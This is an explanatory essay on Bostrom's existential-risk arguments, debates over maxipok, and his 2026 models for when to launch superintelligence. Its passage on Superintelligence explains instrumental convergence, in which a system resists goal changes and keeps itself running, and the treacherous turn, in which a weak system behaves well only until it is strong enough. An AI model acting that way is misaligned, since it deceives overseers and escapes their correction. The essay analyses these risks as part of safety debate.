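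In a reply in the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord agrees that risk must become very low for humanity to last a billion years. But he says there only has to be some chance of this happening, and the efforts Bostrom is evaluating don't have to bring it about. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so risks near one in a billion per year do occur in nature. Ord thinks a one-in-a-million chance that humanity becomes this safe would be enough for Bostrom's calculation, and that the real chance is much higher. He also says that Earth's capacity is a rough guide to future population, but probably a better one than extrapolating current trends for millions of years.

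If humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming safe for good, the expected number of future lives in the conservative example falls from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁰, and Bostrom's reduction in risk is worth about a hundred lives, too few to support his argument. If the chance is one in ten, the reduction is still worth ten million lives, and with 10⁵² lives at stake almost any chance is enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely humanity is to become safe for good. Thorstad's models with a constant 20% risk seem overconfident because they put that probability at zero, but Bostrom's example is worse because it implicitly puts it at one.

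Ord suggests that critics would do better to object that much of the expected value in these calculations comes from a small chance of an extremely long future, and that perhaps we shouldn't compare such options by expected value at all. He has in mind Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Bostrom's example with 10⁵² lives and a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰ is particularly vulnerable to this objection, and correcting his multiplication makes it more so.

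### A safer future or a better one?

One can accept that the far future matters most and still reject maxipok. Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Guive Assadi do so in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which they summarize in a forum post, *Against Maxipok* (2026). They divide the value of an action into its existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the total is

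(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

where *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* is the value of the future if we do. The subscript 1 means that we take the action, and 0 means that we waste the opportunity.

Their main example is a proposed world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the government would lower the expected value of the future from 0.99 of its full value to 0.95. Maxipok still favors the government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

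The example depends on the risk lasting for only one century. If terrorists had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, and only the government could stop them, humanity's chance of surviving without the government would fall below 95% after six centuries, so the government would be the better choice. Still, the example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer.

Defending maxipok as a general rule requires assuming that the future will almost certainly be either very good or nearly worthless, and that nothing we do can put it in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They quote Bostrom's defense along these lines, in which he wrote that extinction is "quite dichotomous" and mentioned the idea that many civilizations that did well enough would eventually do about as well as possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good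 and not care, or avoid learning it.

MacAskill and Assadi consider two other arguments for Dichotomy. The first is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. A large happy civilization might already be close to it, so most futures in which we survive would be about equally good. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad a future can be, so the bad futures would still vary enormously. The second is that the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than the rest, so any civilization that missed them would be nearly worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this, but point out that several groups might divide up space and only some of them might use their share well. The value of the future could then be anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on how much space those groups got.

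Maxipok could also hold if small improvements faded over time. But MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. Lock-in is the point at which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. An advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against backups. Groups that settle other star systems might keep them forever, because the distances would make them hard to attack. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want altruists to work on "grand challenges", in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as the rights of digital beings and the governance of space.

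Several replies on the Effective Altruism Forum defend maxipok as a practical guide. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with the alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi turn maxipok into the stricter claim that, in the most important decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubts that he would have accepted this even when he broadly believed in maxipok. He also prefers a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which *most* lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes.

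Cotton-Barratt's reply fits Bostrom's description of maxipok, and the world-government example does not refute it, since a useful rule can have exceptions. But the reply does not establish how common the exceptions are. Cotton-Barratt says he would want practical guidance for finding better options before giving up maxipok, and that MacAskill and Assadi offer some suggestions without showing that following them would do more good. Another commenter points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

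## What does the site say about AI, and how has Bostrom's position moved since?

Existential-risk.org has very little about AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's version of the FAQ lists machine superintelligence, advanced synthetic biology and nanotechnology weapons as three technologies that might arrive later this century and seem to carry significant existential risk. The next sentence adds a longer list of risks, from nuclear arms races and climate change to the shutdown of our simulation. Bostrom doesn't say which of these risks is the largest, or how a superintelligence might do harm. None of the annotated entries in the institute's reading list is mainly about AI.

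Bostrom still considered AI one of the most important risks. In the 2013 paper, he expects that if more money became available for research on existential risk, too much of it would go to fairly minor risks that established disciplines can study by familiar methods, or to global catastrophes that involve little or no existential risk. Researchers would have to change direction to work on the areas he considers far more important. He lists machine superintelligence first among these, ahead of advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism, the simulation hypothesis and synthetic biology.

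### AI in the 2013 paper

The site describes a future in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence but the machines are not conscious. Such a civilization could be rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom classes this waste of humanity's potential as a "flawed realization". In his milder versions, conscious minds exist, but there are far fewer than the same resources could have supported, or a vast number are much less happy than they could have been. All of this could happen without a machine disobeying anyone. For example, the builders might get the system they wanted but mistakenly believe it is conscious.

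Bostrom also worries that competition among a large population of machine intelligences could gradually reduce humanity's long-term potential. He cites the economist Robin Hanson on this kind of evolutionary and economic competition. The harm would presumably come about because minds that put all their resources into competing would outcompete those that don't. War between major powers could have a similar effect. Bostrom thinks the transition to technological maturity may be humanity's last chance to achieve the global coordination that would prevent these outcomes.

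After that transition, superintelligence becomes a protection. A mature civilization would either be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, which would make it better at foreseeing dangers and planning for them. AI is also a large part of what Bostrom thinks humanity stands to gain. One of his examples of mature technology is the ability to build sentient, superintelligent minds, and his estimate of 10⁵² future lives assumes that most minds will run on computers.

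One remark in the paper anticipates Bostrom's later work. He says that minds running on computers, and people with good enough medicine, could live for an extremely long time. He concludes that even someone with a person-affecting view should judge a mature civilization by its long-run prospects rather than by how good life is at the start.

### How would a machine come to act against people?

Bostrom doesn't answer this question in the site's main paper, but he does so briefly in the 2002 paper on the site's reading list. There he lists sudden disasters that could end intelligent life, ordered roughly by probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. He suggests that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humanity.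 For example, if asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

The example shows how a harmless request could end badly. But Bostrom assumes that the machine's intelligence would give it enough power, and he doesn't explain why its makers would fail to notice the problem or switch it off.

He supplied the missing argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a system could be brilliant and still pursue something worthless. Almost any goal would give the system reasons to keep running, to stop people from changing the goal, and to acquire more resources. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), credits Bostrom with developing this idea, called instrumental convergence, alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro.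 A weak system would also have a reason to behave well only until it was strong enough to get its way. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, and it means that good behavior in tests is weak evidence of safety. Much of the book is about preventing disaster by limiting what a system can do or by shaping its goals.

The book uses the giant calculator example again, this time with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as the problem to solve. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that AI proved the hypothesis in 2026, and the catastrophe in Bostrom's example did not follow. This is not much evidence against Bostrom, because his example was about a far more powerful system with no other goal.

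Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, finds this style of argument too theoretical. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, quotes him as saying that clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out to be wrong, and that it is hard to predict from first principles how a system will generalize across millions of environments. Häggström replies that Amodei should explain concretely why the predictions would fail in ways that benefit humanity. This seems right, because an unpredictable system is not reassuring either.

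### Should people stop technological progress?

If technology is the main source of existential risk, stopping it might look like the obvious solution. The answer in the Future of Humanity Institute's FAQ is no, for five reasons:

- Some technologies reduce risks that come from nature or from other technologies.
- Never developing advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe.
- People may sometimes have reasons to act other than minimizing existential risk.
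- Even a great effort to halt progress would probably fail, and the resulting disruption, conflict or unilateral relinquishment could easily increase the risk.
- There are more cost-effective ways to reduce existential risk.

Bostrom allows an exception for particular technologies or applications that it makes sense to stop or delay, such as biological weapons. He doesn't say whether superintelligence might be another exception, and he admits that the best technology policy is difficult to work out.

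The leading AI companies now discuss this question in public. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) that they want the leading companies to agree on these limits and to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Landymore reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" the same day and delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

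Most of the FAQ's reasons are weak objections to the OpenAI proposal, since Altman and Brockman want to keep building more capable AI. The fourth reason is still relevant, because a company that was alone in keeping to the limits might just fall behind the others. The second would become relevant if the limits stopped rising.

The deeper disagreement is about what to protect. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, never being able to build it could count as permanent stagnation, while replacement by intelligent machines would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

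### The case for launching soon

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers when to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone but might also cure aging. It responds partly to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill him immediately, but who will die of the disease without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a roulette player is safe until he pulls the trigger.

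Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout, so he counts only the interests of people already alive. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including simulations, aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability that the AI kills everyone. This holds if *x* is below about 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

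The next model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that the risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress (−ln 0.9, or about 0.105). This comes to 18.6%, which takes 8.1 months. After that, another year of waiting would lower the risk by less than two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, most of whom a launch would probably have saved.

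The answer is less precise than it looks. Launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting 8.1 months adds less than one year. The result also depends on the assumptions. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. Adding moderate risk aversion to those two assumptions makes the best delay 1.1 years. In a note at the top of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

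### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In later models, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between having it and deploying it fully. He doesn't define AGI precisely, but it roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the actual system and get its help, then to slow as they run out of easier problems.

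In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before deployment is 9.4 months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years. Deployment would then come about four and a half years sooner, with a risk of about 10.5% instead of 9.4%. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

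Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire. If people pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, they may be less willing to pause when it matters. Development could move to military programs or less cooperative countries, and enforcement could require a dangerous amount of state power. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Several of these points expand on the FAQ's 2013 reasons for not stopping technological progress.

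Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that leads are currently only a few months long. He is more worried about government moratoriums and global bans, although he thinks the United States and China might usefully agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking compliance.

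### Does this contradict maxipok?

The advice to launch soon doesn't follow from maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, deaths from aging are not a reason to hurry as long as new generations replace the dead. The main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity's future first.

In the example with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, suppose the existential risk from everything except AI is 20% per century. That is the top of the FAQ's range for *all* existential risks, so it should favor a shorter wait. Maximizing the chance of avoiding catastrophe would then mean waiting about 21 years instead of 8 months, until the risk from AI has fallen to 2%. Under Bostrom's assumptions, about two in five of the people alive today would have died by then. This calculation leaves out the ways a long pause could go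 wrong, but it shows how much the best waiting time depends on whether future people count.

Bostrom does not retract maxipok either. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, which he says in the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "might never get done". In a footnote, he cites his 2003 paper as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal view if they reduce existential risk. He is even more relaxed about delay in the 2013 paper on the site, where he says several million years would be "brief" compared with the time available.

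His emphasis has changed, however. On the site he mainly explains why extinction would be so much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. In the 2026 paper, he counts only those deaths as the harm from extinction.

### Criticism and replies

Häggström accepts that Bostrom still considers extinction by AI a serious possibility, which is partly why he finds the paper so reckless. He calls its restriction to the person-affecting view a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom promote haste and then say he was only working out what one moral view implies. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis now and postponing the impersonal one to a future that may never come.

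Häggström also objects that the models count people's well-being and ignore most of their other preferences. Many people now alive care about future generations, and he expects most wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

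He says that the best choice in the models is sometimes to launch immediately despite a 95% risk, but this holds only if safety research makes no progress. With the 3% discount rate, the best choice in that case becomes never to launch. His worry about how policymakers might use Bostrom's work predates the 2026 paper. In a 2016 book, he was uneasy that they might take literally the claim in the site's main paper that a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than a million lives.

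Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar objections on LessWrong, and Bostrom answered many of them. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible moral view and was worth studying separately. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI. Bostrom called this plausible and said he has no particular talent for staying "on message".

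A user called habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. He also complained that Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this depends on the person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that the assumption is in the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than about everyone who might ever live, and that his earlier impersonal papers were even further from normal politics.

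The complaint about the surgery analogy is good, because a patient who dies in an operation leaves other people behind, while a failed launch would leave nobody and prevent all future generations. The analogy works only if you have already decided not to count those generations.

On consent, Bostrom said that one can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. He expects that whatever process settles that question will not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". This may be realistic, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question of whether anyone would be entitled to take the risk.

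Another reader tested how much the results depend on the person-affecting view. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, the best delay in the 20% example rises from 8 months to 11 years. They could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. Even a modest concern for future people would therefore overturn the advice to hurry.

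Other readers asked why Bostrom gave so little attention to ways of saving people without superintelligence, such as better medicine or preserving bodies at low temperatures. He does model a large fall in death rates before launch but doesn't estimate how likely it is. He agreed that progress in these fields would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He wrote that he thinks even the person-affecting view would favor developing AI much more slowly if people could become safe both individually and collectively.
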